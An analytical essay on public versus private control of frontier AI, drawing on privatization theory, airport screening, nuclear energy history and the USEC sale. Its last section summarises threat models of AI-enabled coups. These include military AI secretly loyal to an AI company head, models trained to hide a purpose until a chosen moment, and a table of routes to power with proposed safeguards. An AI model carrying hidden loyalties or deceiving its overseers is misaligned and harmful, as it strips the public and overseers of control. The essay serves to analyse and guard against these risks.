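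Hart and colleagues admit there was no systematic evidence on prison quality, and these few cases can't substitute for it. They conclude that the argument against private prisons is plausible in general and strongest for maximum-security prisons, where controlling the use of force matters most.

The same reasoning favors having private companies make weapons. New designs are extremely valuable, and private firms have more reason than public employees to come up with them. The government can also test whether a missile flies as far and as accurately as the contract requires, so the maker can't easily save money by making it worse.

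A contract may not be enough to control nuclear weapons once they are built. A company that owned a country's arsenal could wait for an emergency and then demand a huge payment before it let anyone use the weapons. A general might try the same, but the government can fire a general on suspicion. With a company, the government would have to wait for a breach of contract, and by then it might be too late.

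Governments should also conduct foreign policy themselves, because they often change their policies toward other countries and no contract can anticipate every change. A private contractor running the State Department could charge extra for each change the contract didn't cover.

### Tasks that need loyalty

Oliver Williamson, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, thought that some of these tasks posed a problem beyond cost-cutting. In *Public and Private Bureaucracies* (1999), he asked why governments rely so heavily on public agencies that nearly everyone considers inefficient. He focused on what the political scientist James Q. Wilson called sovereign tasks, especially foreign affairs.

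Williamson's answer was probity, by which he meant loyalty and integrity in carrying out the task. An ambassador has to report honestly, keep secrets and carry out a new president's policy even if she preferred the old one. A large bonus for closing deals would give her a reason to do otherwise. Public agencies pay steady salaries, offer secure jobs and have many rules for their staff. This makes them slow and expensive, but it helps when a government fears disloyalty more than any other failure.

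He thought a public agency should be used only when markets, private firms and regulation wouldn't work. Dagdeviren and Robertson (2015), in *A Critical Assessment of Transaction Cost Theory and Governance of Public Services*, object that his framework is underdeveloped and deals mostly with sovereign tasks, so it is a poor guide to services such as water supply. It is also a poor guide to most of the AI industry, because work such as improving a chatbot doesn't require the loyalty expected of an ambassador.

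But some decisions about frontier models resemble diplomacy. If a company has a model that can break into power grids, someone has to decide which foreign governments may use it. The company's staff may be honest and patriotic and still have to think about investors and overseas customers. Williamson's argument is a good reason for officials to make that decision, but not for them to train the model.

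### "Inherently governmental" work

Similarly, according to the Congressional Research Service, the U.S. Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. Agencies may not hire contractors for such work.

That definition leaves a lot of room for argument, so the White House's Office of Federal Procurement Policy issued more detailed guidance in 2011 with two tests. A task counts if it uses the government's sovereign power, as arresting a suspect or commanding troops does. It also counts if the person doing it must commit the government to a course of action when existing policy doesn't settle the choice. The guidance also identifies critical functions, which an agency needs to stay in control of its mission. Contractors may do some of this work, but the agency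 should keep enough skilled employees to supervise them.

Courts offer limited help in enforcing limits on which functions the government can contract out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*, the executive branch might still be able to contract out a function even if a judge declared it inherently governmental under a constitutional test.

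These rules don't stop an AI company from launching its own product, because they cover only work that the government hires others to do. They are more useful for designing oversight. Under the FRONTIER Act, private evaluators would examine models and the commerce secretary would decide whether to suspend one, which is roughly how the 2011 tests would divide the work. But if the secretary simply accepted every evaluator's verdict, the evaluators would be making the government's decisions.

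### Decisions that lack legitimacy in private hands

The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli argues in *The Privatized State* (2020) that some decisions are illegitimate when a private body makes them, even if it makes them well. Most critics of privatization complain instead about its results, such as violence in private prisons.

Cordelli's argument starts from Kant's view of why people need a state. Without one, each person's rights depend on other people's private judgment of what those rights are. Public institutions solve this by deciding in everyone's name, under rules that citizens have authorized. When a government lets a company decide how to discipline a prisoner or who qualifies for a benefit, people are again subject to someone's private judgment. Even a kind and efficient company has no standing to decide for them. Cordelli doesn't think a contract solves the problem, because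 contractors have to use so much discretion that they end up making policy.

In AI, the argument applies best to catastrophic risk. A company that accepts a 1% chance of disaster to launch earlier does so on behalf of billions of people. Even if the risk is reasonable, those people could fairly question the company's right to take it.

Companies put strangers at risk every day, but within limits that public bodies set. A trucking firm doesn't need public authority to choose its routes, but it must follow speed limits and safety rules. Cordelli is writing about jobs that the state hands over, and releasing software has never been the state's job. Her argument therefore applies to AI companies only if deciding how much catastrophic risk the public should bear is already a public matter. It probably is, since governments make that decision for nuclear plants and airliners.

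Cordelli's standard is demanding for officials too. In 2026 the Trump administration limited the release of a model without a clear law, and it later wrote a testing framework that it kept secret. Neither was clearly done under rules that citizens had authorized. A published law that set an acceptable level of risk and let an official block a release would come much closer to meeting the standard, and it wouldn't require the state to own an AI company.

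### Airport screening before and after 2001

Airport screening is a useful test of these theories because the United States moved it from private companies to the government and then let some airports return to private screeners. Before September 2001, airlines hired private companies to screen passengers under Federal Aviation Administration rules. Passengers couldn't tell a careful search from a careless one, and a missed weapon hardly ever led to an attack, so an airline could hire the cheapest contractor and rarely suffer for it. Congressional auditors reported in 2000 that turnover among screeners at 19 large airports averaged 126% a year, largely because of low pay.

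Hart and colleagues would expect this when a company can cut costs in ways that customers don't notice. It is less clear that poor screening made the September 11 attacks possible. The rules at the time allowed knives with blades shorter than four inches, so even a careful screener might have let the hijackers' knives through.

In November 2001 Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over screening at nearly all commercial airports within a year. The government also raised screeners' pay, increased their training and banned knives. Because these changes happened together, nobody can say how much of any improvement came from the federal takeover itself.

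Congress kept private screeners at five airports for a two-year trial, and since 2004 any commercial airport has been able to apply for them through the Screening Partnership Program. The TSA chooses and supervises the contractors. San Francisco International, which had 54.5 million passengers in 2025, is in the program, according to Airport Improvement's *How Privatized Screening is Reshaping Security at Select U.S. Airports* (2026).

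The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made the most careful public comparison. Its *Screening Partnership Program* (2012) compared 16 airports that had private screeners with the averages for airports of similar size and for the whole country between 2009 and 2011.

Private screeners usually did better than average on the annual skills tests that all screeners must pass. They beat the average about half the time at spotting fake weapons that a computer adds to X-ray images of real bags. But when the TSA sent people posing as travelers to see how clearly and calmly screeners dealt with passengers, most of the six airports with private screeners that they visited scored below average.

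GAO warned that these differences might have nothing to do with who employed the screeners. An airport near a tourist resort, for example, gets more inexperienced travelers, who carry more forbidden items and take longer to search. GAO also examined undercover tests in which people tried to get guns, knives and fake bombs through checkpoints. These tests come closest to measuring how well screening stops weapons, but the results are classified.

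Some results of undercover tests of airport screeners have leaked. *USA Today* reported in 2007 that screeners had missed about 75% of fake bombs at Los Angeles, 60% at Chicago O'Hare and 20% at San Francisco, the only one of the three with private screeners. ABC News reported in 2015 that investigators had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. A few leaked tests can't establish that private screeners are better, but they make it hard to believe that making screeners federal employees is enough to make screening good.

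The cost comparisons were unreliable at first. The TSA's early estimates left out part of the cost of federal screening, which made contractors look relatively expensive. After GAO objected, a better estimate put the cost of private screening just 3% above that of federal screening in 2011. The TSA also had an interest in the result, because it was comparing its own workforce with a rival. In January 2011 its administrator refused to admit more airports without "a clear and substantial advantage", and the agency turned several away. Congress changed the law a year later to make refusals harder. By 2014, ten years after the program began, the agency had improved how it monitored private and federal screeners, according to GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2014).

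Hart and colleagues' theory predicts small differences in this program. By law, contractors must follow the same procedures as the TSA, meet the same hiring and training standards, and pay their staff at least as much, so they have few ways to save money by lowering quality. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how private screeners would behave with more freedom, and the years before 2001 are a better guide. Attacks are also too rare to tell from the two groups' records which would be more likely to stop one.

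The argument returned in 2026, when President Trump's budget proposal called for handing more airport security to private companies. *TSA security to be privatized at Tampa International Airport* (Skores and Luhby, 2026) reported the proposal. In May the TSA launched Gold+, a plan to let contractors run more of the operation and its technology. *TSA Privatization Returns Airport Security to a Dangerous Past* (Wimbish, 2026) compared such plans with the system before 2001. That comparison overlooks that Gold+ contractors would still have had to meet TSA standards and use equipment the agency approved.

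The TSA dropped Gold+ on August 24, before any airport had switched. According to *TSA Scraps ‘Gold+’* (Vasile, 2026), the union for about 47,000 TSA officers had campaigned against it and sued for records of how the agency designed it. Hours before the cancellation, Tampa's airport, which had signed up to study the plan, decided to keep federal screeners. The TSA says it will "evolve" the older program instead but hasn't explained how.

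### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Taken together, these theories and cases suggest five conditions that strengthen the case for public control, and sometimes for the state doing a job itself:

- Nobody can write important parts of the job's quality into a contract or rule.
- A failure could do more harm than a company could pay for.
- The job involves coercion or military force.
- Competition doesn't protect the people whom a failure would hurt.
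- The state has people who can do the job well.

The arguments for government control apply better to single tasks than to a whole industry. American planners made this kind of distinction for nuclear energy in 1946, when they separated dangerous activities from safe ones.

Much of a frontier model's quality is easy to see. Customers soon notice if it writes bad code, and a company that builds a better model can earn billions from it. Innovation matters at least as much here as in weapons design. The theory therefore clearly supports having private companies build the models.

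Safety is much harder for customers to see, and in this respect AI is more like a prison than a missile. A government can measure a missile's range, but it has no agreed test for whether an AI model is too dangerous to release. Better tests would strengthen the case for private development, because officials who can measure a danger reliably can set a limit on it and leave the work to companies.

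State ownership might not help with dangers that officials can't see, either. Hart and colleagues assume that the government and the manager both know what the manager has done, even if neither could prove it in court. That is why a public manager in their theory can't make a harmful cut without permission. Officials know far less than that about frontier models. The director of a state laboratory under pressure to beat China could skip a test as quietly as a company could.

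Frontier AI also meets the condition about harm, because it could cause more damage than its developer could pay for. That calls for safety rules that apply before a model is released, and a government can impose such rules on a private company.

The condition about military force gives reasons both for and against government ownership. Officers and elected leaders should decide when to use AI to kill people or to attack another country's networks, for the same reasons that they control nuclear weapons, but they can still buy the models from companies. A company with a model far ahead of all others could refuse to supply it in a war, or charge whatever it wanted, which is the danger that Hart and colleagues saw in a private arsenal. The threat is weaker while the military has several suppliers, as it does now. If one developer pulled far ahead, the case for the government to own that developer,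 or to build a public alternative, would become much stronger.

In Hart and colleagues' theory, private supply gives the best possible result, and public supply does worse, when customers can judge quality and many companies compete. Tutoring, translation and most office uses of AI come reasonably close to these conditions. But competition doesn't protect people who never chose the product, so deciding how much risk they should bear fits the conditions for public control much better than building the model does.

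The state's ability is the condition most likely to count against public ownership. Frontier researchers earn far more than civil servants, and a government that paid them badly or took their ideas for granted would put them in the position of the public manager with a low λ. An agency needs fewer researchers to check a company's safety tests than to build a competing model. But it does need some, and the immigration service's failure with ESMOR shows that supervisors can have the legal power to act and not use it. A government that can't supervise AI companies would probably struggle to run one, so weak supervision is a poor argument for nationalization.

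Politicians may also choose badly on purpose. Hart and colleagues show that a corrupt politician will privatize too much, because a company that expects years of profit can pay a larger bribe than a public manager whom the government might dismiss. A politician who wants public employees' support will privatize too little. Donations aren't bribes, but the money AI companies and their leaders spent on the 2026 elections is a reason to look closely at any decision to leave a dangerous task to them. The airport screeners' union's claim that only its members can keep passengers safe deserves the same scrutiny.

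## Nuclear energy under state monopoly and after

Supporters of state control over AI cite nuclear energy more often than any other precedent, and the United States has tried both state monopoly and private industry in that field. From 1946 the federal government owned nearly everything in it. The government began admitting private companies in 1954 and sold its uranium enrichment business in 1998.

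### The 1946 plan for public ownership

In January 1946 a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world could keep nuclear energy from being used for war. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, chaired the group. The other members were Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs, and three executives, from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell. Their proposal, now known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, appeared that March in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

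The consultants first considered having countries promise not to build bombs and international inspectors check that they kept the promise. They unanimously concluded that inspection couldn't work as the main safeguard. Making fuel for a power plant and making explosive for a bomb take mostly the same steps, so a reactor producing plutonium wouldn't in itself be illegal. An inspector would have to work out what its owner meant to do with the plutonium.

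Inspectors would also have to watch every stage from the mine onward and understand the work as thoroughly as the people doing it. One estimate called for 300 inspectors at a single plant for enriching uranium (raising its share of the rare isotope that can sustain an explosion). The consultants doubted that good scientists would take a job checking other people's honesty. Without good scientists, the inspectors might not recognize a new kind of bomb factory even while inspecting it.

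The plan therefore called for an international authority to own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and to do all research on nuclear explosives. A country that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for. The authority would also develop nuclear technology itself, so that its staff would know enough to notice cheating.

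Countries and companies could carry out the safe activities. The consultants called an activity safe if it couldn't help anyone make a bomb even when the operator wanted it to, as with radioactive tracers in medicine. They also counted some power reactors as safe, as long as these had a little supervision and ran on "denatured" fuel, which contained a substance that made it unsuitable for bombs. They expected the authority's own plants to produce about half of all nuclear power.

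Denaturing was the weakest part of the plan. Within two weeks of publication, it had drawn enough public questions that General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, called a meeting of scientists to review it, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Diluted uranium is useless for a bomb until someone enriches it again, but nobody has found an equally good way to denature plutonium. Barnard and colleagues had allowed for mistakes like this, warning that the line between safe and dangerous would move and that only an agency able to keep redrawing it would deserve confidence.

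The Soviet Union rejected a revised version of the plan at the United Nations, so nobody tried it. Inspection without ownership has worked better than the consultants expected. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear plants around the world, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. But inspection has also failed in the way the consultants predicted. In the 1980s Iraq secretly enriched uranium by a method from the 1940s, which inspectors weren't looking for because they thought it was obsolete.

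The consultants were writing about countries, which can turn inspectors away at the border. A government has far more power over a company on its own territory, since it can search the company's offices, seize its records and imprison its managers. The consultants' case against relying on inspection is therefore much stronger for an agreement between the United States and China than for American rules on American companies.

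### A monopoly inside the United States

Congress made a similar division at home. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new five-member Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all enriched uranium and plutonium in the country, and of every plant that could make enough of either for a bomb within a reasonable time. Anyone who lost material to the government would get just compensation. The act also revoked private patents on making bomb material, again with compensation.

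| Activity | Acheson-Lilienthal plan | 1946 Act | By the end of 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining uranium | International authority | Companies, with a license to sell or ship the ore | Companies, with a license |
| Enriching uranium | International authority | Federal government | Federal government |
| Owning enriched uranium or plutonium | International authority, for anything usable in a bomb | Federal government | Companies, with a license |
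| Running power reactors | Authority for about half the power, others for the rest | Federal government | Companies, with a license |
| Research on bombs | International authority | Federal government | Federal government |

Even this monopoly depended on private companies. The act let the commission hire contractors to run its plants, provided they accepted frequent inspections and didn't subcontract without permission. General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, and Union Carbide ran the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The government decided what the companies made and owned all of it.

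The monopoly achieved its most important aim, because no American company has ever built a nuclear weapon for itself or sold one to a foreign government. It is uncertain how much state ownership contributed to this, since a licensing law with severe penalties might have done the same. Even with ownership, the government couldn't always track its material. In 1965 the commission found that a private fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, couldn't account for about 200 pounds of highly enriched uranium, most of it government property. Some investigators suspected that it had gone to Israel, but nobody proved it.

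State control didn't keep the bomb secret for long. Soviet spies copied the design at Los Alamos, a government laboratory under military guard, and the Soviet Union tested its own version in August 1949.

### Companies enter the industry

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. Walker and Wellock (2010) explain in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that the country did not urgently need the electricity, but officials feared falling behind Britain and, above all, the Soviet Union. Commissioner Thomas Murray warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" that could draw energy-hungry countries to the Soviet side. Some people now give fear of a foreign rival as a reason to nationalize AI, but in 1954 it was a reason to end a state monopoly.

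The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies build and own reactors if they got two licenses from the Atomic Energy Commission, one for construction and one for operation. The commission could allow construction to start while some safety questions were still open, but it had to be satisfied that the finished plant was safe before it approved operation. The government still owned the fuel.

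Companies were slow to respond because nuclear plants cost more than coal plants and nobody expected quick profits. The commission offered research in its own laboratories and free use of government fuel for seven years. Five companies or groups of companies had announced plans by August 1955. Some Democrats in Congress thought that was too few and wanted the government to build six pilot reactors itself, but their bill narrowly failed in 1956.

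Liability for accidents was a bigger obstacle. Private insurers offered at most $60 million of coverage per reactor, more than any other industry could get, but far less than a serious accident might cost. General Electric told Congress that without a law on insurance it would stop work on a reactor it was building in Illinois. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 promised up to $500 million of government money on top of the private insurance and capped the companies' liability at the combined total. According to Walker and Wellock, Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure "rather arbitrarily" because he didn't want to give the industry a blank check.

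A study for the commission that same year estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage, of which the $560 million total would have covered 8%. The cap therefore removed most of whatever fear of lawsuits the companies had and left safety mainly to the licensing staff. Victims did gain something, since a bankrupt power company might have paid them much less. Congress later replaced the government's money with a pool that reactor owners pay into after an accident, and the total available is now about $16 billion.

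In August 1964 Congress let companies own the nuclear material too. A clause in that law, reproduced on the legal reference site CustomsMobile, preserves the government's full power to regulate privately owned material. A power company could now own plutonium, but it still needed the commission's permission to do almost anything with it.

### One agency as promoter and regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission to make weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, said in 1955 that the great danger was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the industry at birth.

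The conflict became public a year later. A group of power companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build an experimental type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's panel of outside safety experts reported that there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. While the application was under review, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commission refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and in August 1956 it approved construction by three votes to one.

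The commission did require the companies to settle the safety questions before running the reactor, and they eventually got their operating license. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt and little radiation escaped, but the experts had good reason to ask for more evidence.

By the late 1960s power companies were ordering reactors several times larger than any in operation. If the cooling system of such a reactor failed, the melted fuel might break through the building meant to contain it, so safety depended on emergency cooling. In late 1970 and early 1971 the commission's engineers tested this cooling on a model with a core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the core.

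The model differed a great deal from a real reactor, so the result didn't prove that real cooling systems would fail. But the commission tried to keep the result from the public and even from its own oversight committee in Congress. According to Walker and Wellock, it did so because power companies were demanding faster licenses and because it was trying to win President Nixon's support for an advanced reactor program. It had already diverted money from safety research to that program. When the results came out, the commission had to hold hearings that lasted 135 days.

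The Atomic Energy Commission had too few regulatory staff. Between 1965 and 1970, their number grew by about 50% while the licensing and inspection workload grew by about 600%. Companies complained about delays, and opponents of nuclear power said the agency cared more about reactors than about safety.

Congress had considered separating the two jobs in 1956, but its staff advised against it, mainly because they thought few qualified people would want to work for an agency that only regulated. Congress acted after the 1973 oil crisis, partly because Nixon wanted an agency that would license plants faster. President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and the commission's successors opened on January 19, 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and another agency, which soon became part of the new Energy Department,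 took over weapons and research.

The NRC (2014) says the country led the way in credible oversight by "separating the regulator from the promoter." The agency has an obvious interest in that view, and Walker and Wellock wrote their history as NRC employees. Still, they credit the old commission with careful technical standards, often imposed against the industry's wishes. The new agency did not guarantee safety, since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened four years after it opened.

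More recent critics say the NRC is too cautious. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, trace five decades of attempts to reform it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. An agency responsible only for safety will be blamed for an accident but seldom for a plant that was never built, so it may well require too many precautions. That is a reason for deadlines and for Congress to watch the costs, but not for having one agency both regulate and promote nuclear power again.

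### Secrets at the government's own plants

The government's worst secrets were about its own weapons work. In December 1949, operators at Hanford deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, apparently to practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants. People living downwind didn't find out until 1986. By comparison, the Three Mile Island accident released less than 20 curies of the same kind of iodine.

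Nuclear tests in Nevada spread much more radioactive material. After fallout began to spoil photographic film in the early 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission gave film manufacturers advance notice of tests, but it didn't warn families whose children drank milk from cows grazing downwind. The commission publicly played down the risk, although it tightened its radiation limits after scientists and the press made fallout a political issue. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that radioactive iodine from the tests might cause 10,000 to 75,000 cases of thyroid cancer.

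Workers at the enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio also worked with contaminated materials without knowing it, according to revelations cited in the House Committee on Commerce's hearing record, *Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (2000). Later that year, Congress set up a compensation program for nuclear weapons workers, which has since paid out more than $20 billion.

American commercial reactors have a better record. No one is known to have died of radiation from an accident at one, while three servicemen died in 1961 when a small Army reactor exploded in Idaho. The comparison isn't quite fair, because weapons work is dirtier than making electricity and the government was in a hurry to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. But commercial reactors also had an outside regulator, which the weapons plants lacked. Even now the Energy Department enforces most of the safety rules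 at its own weapons plants, and the independent board that Congress created in 1988 to oversee them can only advise.

### The sale of the enrichment business

The government built its enrichment plants in Paducah, Kentucky, and near Portsmouth, Ohio, in the 1950s to supply the weapons program, and later used them to make fuel for power companies. Congress turned the business into a government-owned company, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), and authorized its sale in 1996. Representative Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican, said at a House hearing that the government "had no business" running a company that sold only to private customers. According to Government Executive (2001), supporters expected to repeat the successful 1987 sale of the freight railroad Conrail.

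But USEC also had a role in disarmament. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian weapons over 20 years, as the GAO's *U.S. Purchase of Russian Uranium* (2000) describes. That was enough for more than 20,000 warheads, according to the Columbia Climate School's *Gerald W. Grandey Oral History*. Russia diluted the uranium until it was suitable only for power plants, and USEC, the sole American buyer, resold it to power companies.

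Joseph Stiglitz, who chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers and later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued within the government against the sale. He said a private USEC would lose money on every Russian shipment because it could enrich uranium for less than it had to pay Russia. Its shareholders would therefore want to buy as little Russian uranium as possible, even though it was in the country's interest to buy as much as possible. His council considered using a regulator to control this conflict, or threatening to find another buyer, and concluded that neither would work.

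Figures from the hearing show the size of the conflict. Enrichment companies measure their work in separative work units. USEC bought 5.5 million units a year from Russia at about $88 each, but for most of the year it could produce an extra unit itself for about $60. USEC said the Russian deal cost its shareholders about $100 million a year.

The conflict had started before the sale. Falkenrath (1996) described it while the government still owned USEC. Stiglitz testified that during that time the company had turned down a Russian offer of much more uranium and paid Russia to keep quiet about it. A government that tells its own company to act commercially can evidently create much the same problem as a private owner. The sale made the problem harder to fix, because the president could no longer replace the managers, who then had a legal duty to shareholders.

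The government sold its shares in USEC in July 1998 at $14.25 each. Shipments from Russia soon stopped, largely because the sale had disrupted the market for natural uranium, and Congress spent $325 million to restart them. In late 1999 USEC threatened to give up its role in the deal unless it got another $200 million. The government refused, and USEC stayed. By April 2000 its shares had fallen to about $4.50.

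USEC had also promised to keep both enrichment plants open through 2004. Its agreement with the Treasury allowed exceptions, one of which applied if the company's credit rating fell below investment grade, so USEC could escape the promise by making its own finances worse. In February 2000 USEC announced that it would buy back 20 million of its own shares despite poor profits, and a rating agency promptly downgraded it to junk. Richard Miller, an analyst for the plant workers' union, told Congress that the company had caused the downgrade on purpose. His members' jobs were at stake and he couldn't prove the motive, but a Morgan Stanley analyst had described the same way to close a plant. USEC stopped enriching uranium in Ohio in 2001.

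In the Arms Control Association's *A Response to Thomas Neff's 'Decision Time for the HEU Deal'*, USEC argued that its interests and the country's were "aligned", and pointed out that private firms build submarines and stealth aircraft. That comparison leaves out the main problem, which is that USEC was supposed to buy from a competitor at a loss, while the government pays Lockheed Martin a profit on every stealth aircraft. UxC, a consulting firm for the uranium trade, made a better defense when it argued that a private company couldn't justify buying almost half its supply for more than its own production cost, and that the government would gain nothing by forcing it to. This argument implies that the government should have paid for disarmament itself if it wanted it.

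The strongest point in USEC's favor is that the deal succeeded. The Columbia Climate School's *Fletcher Newton Oral History* (2026) confirms that all 500 tons had left Russia's weapons stockpile by 2013. Stiglitz was right about the conflict of interest, which caused delay, bailouts and much anxious diplomacy but did not make the deal fail.

USEC stopped enriching uranium at Paducah, its last working plant, in 2013 and filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. That left the United States with one commercial enrichment plant, in New Mexico, which belongs to Urenco, a European company partly owned by the British and Dutch governments. American power companies came to rely on Russia for about a quarter of their enriched uranium. In 2024 Congress banned these imports, with exceptions until 2028, and in January 2026 the Energy Department committed $2.7 billion to three companies, including USEC's successor,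 to rebuild the industry.

Private ownership doesn't fully explain the collapse. USEC's plants dated from the 1950s and used enormous amounts of electricity, while Urenco had cheaper machines called centrifuges. Demand for fuel also fell after the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, Japan. The US government made the costliest technical mistake while it still owned the business. In 1985, the Energy Department abandoned an unfinished centrifuge plant after spending about $3 billion on it, and chose to develop laser technology instead. USEC dropped the laser project in 1999, less than a year after telling investors it was the company's future.

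### How far the comparison with AI goes

State ownership of nuclear material was practical because large-scale production of atomic energy needed uranium, which a government can weigh, guard and check for losses. Barnard and colleagues wrote that control would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from "clay or iron". The weights of an AI model, by contrast, are a computer file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, and nobody can get every copy back.

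Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them, very few factories can make them, and large data centers are hard to hide. But uranium had few other uses in 1946, so an unauthorized mine was suspicious in itself. Companies use the same chips for weather forecasts, films and drug research, so officials who found a large data center would still have to learn what it was computing. The consultants hoped to avoid this kind of inspection problem by having an international authority own the mines.

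The safeguards that developers build into their models resemble denaturing. Both make a dangerous product safer to distribute, but someone may be able to undo them. Undoing the dilution of uranium requires an enrichment plant, while a skilled user can often remove a model's safeguards with a modest amount of extra training once the developer has published its weights.

In 1946 the government already owned the plants, knew the secrets and had most of the experts working for it, because it had paid for the Manhattan Project. The monopoly therefore took very little from anyone. Private investors paid for frontier AI, so a state that wanted the same position today would have to buy or seize some of the most valuable companies in the world and learn what they know. The Atomic Energy Commission ran short of reviewers even though the government had invented the technology, and an AI agency would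 begin much further behind.

The 1946 monopoly also did little economic harm at first, because there was no nuclear power industry to hold back. Congress ended it after eight years, once it thought the monopoly was making the country lose its lead. A similar monopoly on AI would do economic harm from the first day, because millions of people already use frontier models for ordinary work.

The peaceful and military uses of nuclear energy overlapped for most of their development, and the consultants dealt with this by sorting activities instead of putting the whole field under one owner. Governments could do some of this for AI, for example by reserving the design of cyberweapons for the military and requiring a license to train models on data about dangerous viruses. General-purpose models are harder to sort. A reactor can run on uranium that is too dilute for a bomb, but a model that is good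 at finding security holes for a bank to fix is also good at finding them for a thief.

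## Whether the state can be trusted with power over AI

A government that took control of frontier AI to protect the public would also gain a tool it could use against the public. AI models can already help a government read people's messages, write propaganda and pick which of a million taxpayers to audit. Nuclear weapons, which can't do these things, gave governments enormous power over one another but much less over their own citizens.

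This objection doesn't depend on trusting AI companies. A company that cares only about profit may still be less dangerous than a government with the same models, because the company has competitors and doesn't have an army.

### One project instead of several

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines the most centralized version of public control in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people can. In the paper, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would change if the United States and its allies merged their leading developers into one project.

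Critics of a single government-led AI project expect it to concentrate power, partly because it would have no Western rivals. It would have more chips and researchers than any company has today, and few outsiders would know enough to notice if its leaders misused them. Companies have a good reason to publicize dangerous flaws they find in competitors' models, but a sole project would have no Western competitor to expose its flaws.

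The project would also have less reason to share its best models. OpenAI sells access to its models partly because customers would otherwise go to Anthropic or Google. A monopoly could keep its strongest models for itself, leaving everyone else, including Congress and the press, with weaker ones.

The president can't closely supervise five AI companies but could supervise a single project. The government and the developer would then be less independent of each other.

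Hadshar and Davidson consider limiting these dangers by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and by legally barring the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But the project's leaders could later drop such rules, whereas a company that stops serving its customers loses them to a competitor. They also ask what would stop a project with so much power from ignoring its checks, and say they have seen no convincing plan.

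Even so, they say it is "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad, and call it "probably net bad" only as a best guess. That guess assumes that the government could regulate competing companies and protect all of them from theft, and that China would respond to a single American project by speeding up its own work. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% and thought a single project would cut it sharply could reasonably accept a higher risk of dictatorship.

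One of these assumptions has weakened since 2024. Forethought compares a single project with competing companies under good regulation, but Congress still hasn't passed a law on frontier models. The alternative to centralization may therefore be worse than Hadshar and Davidson hoped. Their argument also applies to a private monopoly. They suggest requiring any company that pulls far ahead to sell its rivals models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

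### How a few people could seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes the worst outcome of concentrated power, a coup carried out with the help of AI. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry out orders, and they can refuse. Military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to do the same.

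AI that could replace those people would remove this protection. A president might insist that military robots obey him personally, and he would have a respectable argument because he is the commander in chief. The designers might tell the robots to follow both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority.

The head of an AI company could use a less visible method, ordering the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could do the same to its successors, and the military might eventually buy one of these systems. Researchers have already trained models to hide a purpose until a chosen moment, although in 2025 this deception was still basic and easy to discover.

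A small group could also keep exclusive access to the best models for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. The table lists five routes to power that combine these dangers.

| Route | Who could most easily take it | Main safeguards proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI obeys one leader | A president or senior officer | Divide control so that no one person commands enough machines for a coup; train military AI to refuse illegal orders |
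| Military AI is secretly loyal to an outsider | The head of an AI company or project | Independent audits of models, training data and code; several suppliers |
| Someone hacks the military's AI | Anyone with far better hacking models than everyone else | Use those models to secure critical systems before releasing them widely |
| Someone secretly builds a robot army | The head of a dominant AI company, or an official who abuses military purchasing | Oversight of AI weapons research by several public bodies |
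| An elected leader removes the limits on his own power | A president or prime minister | Ban partisan use of government AI; share models for planning and strategy widely |

An elected leader wouldn't need robots to abuse power. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they don't have the staff. With enough AI agents, an administration could examine every tax return its opponents had filed and leave its friends alone. It could also use agents to replace civil servants who might refuse an improper order or tell a reporter about it.

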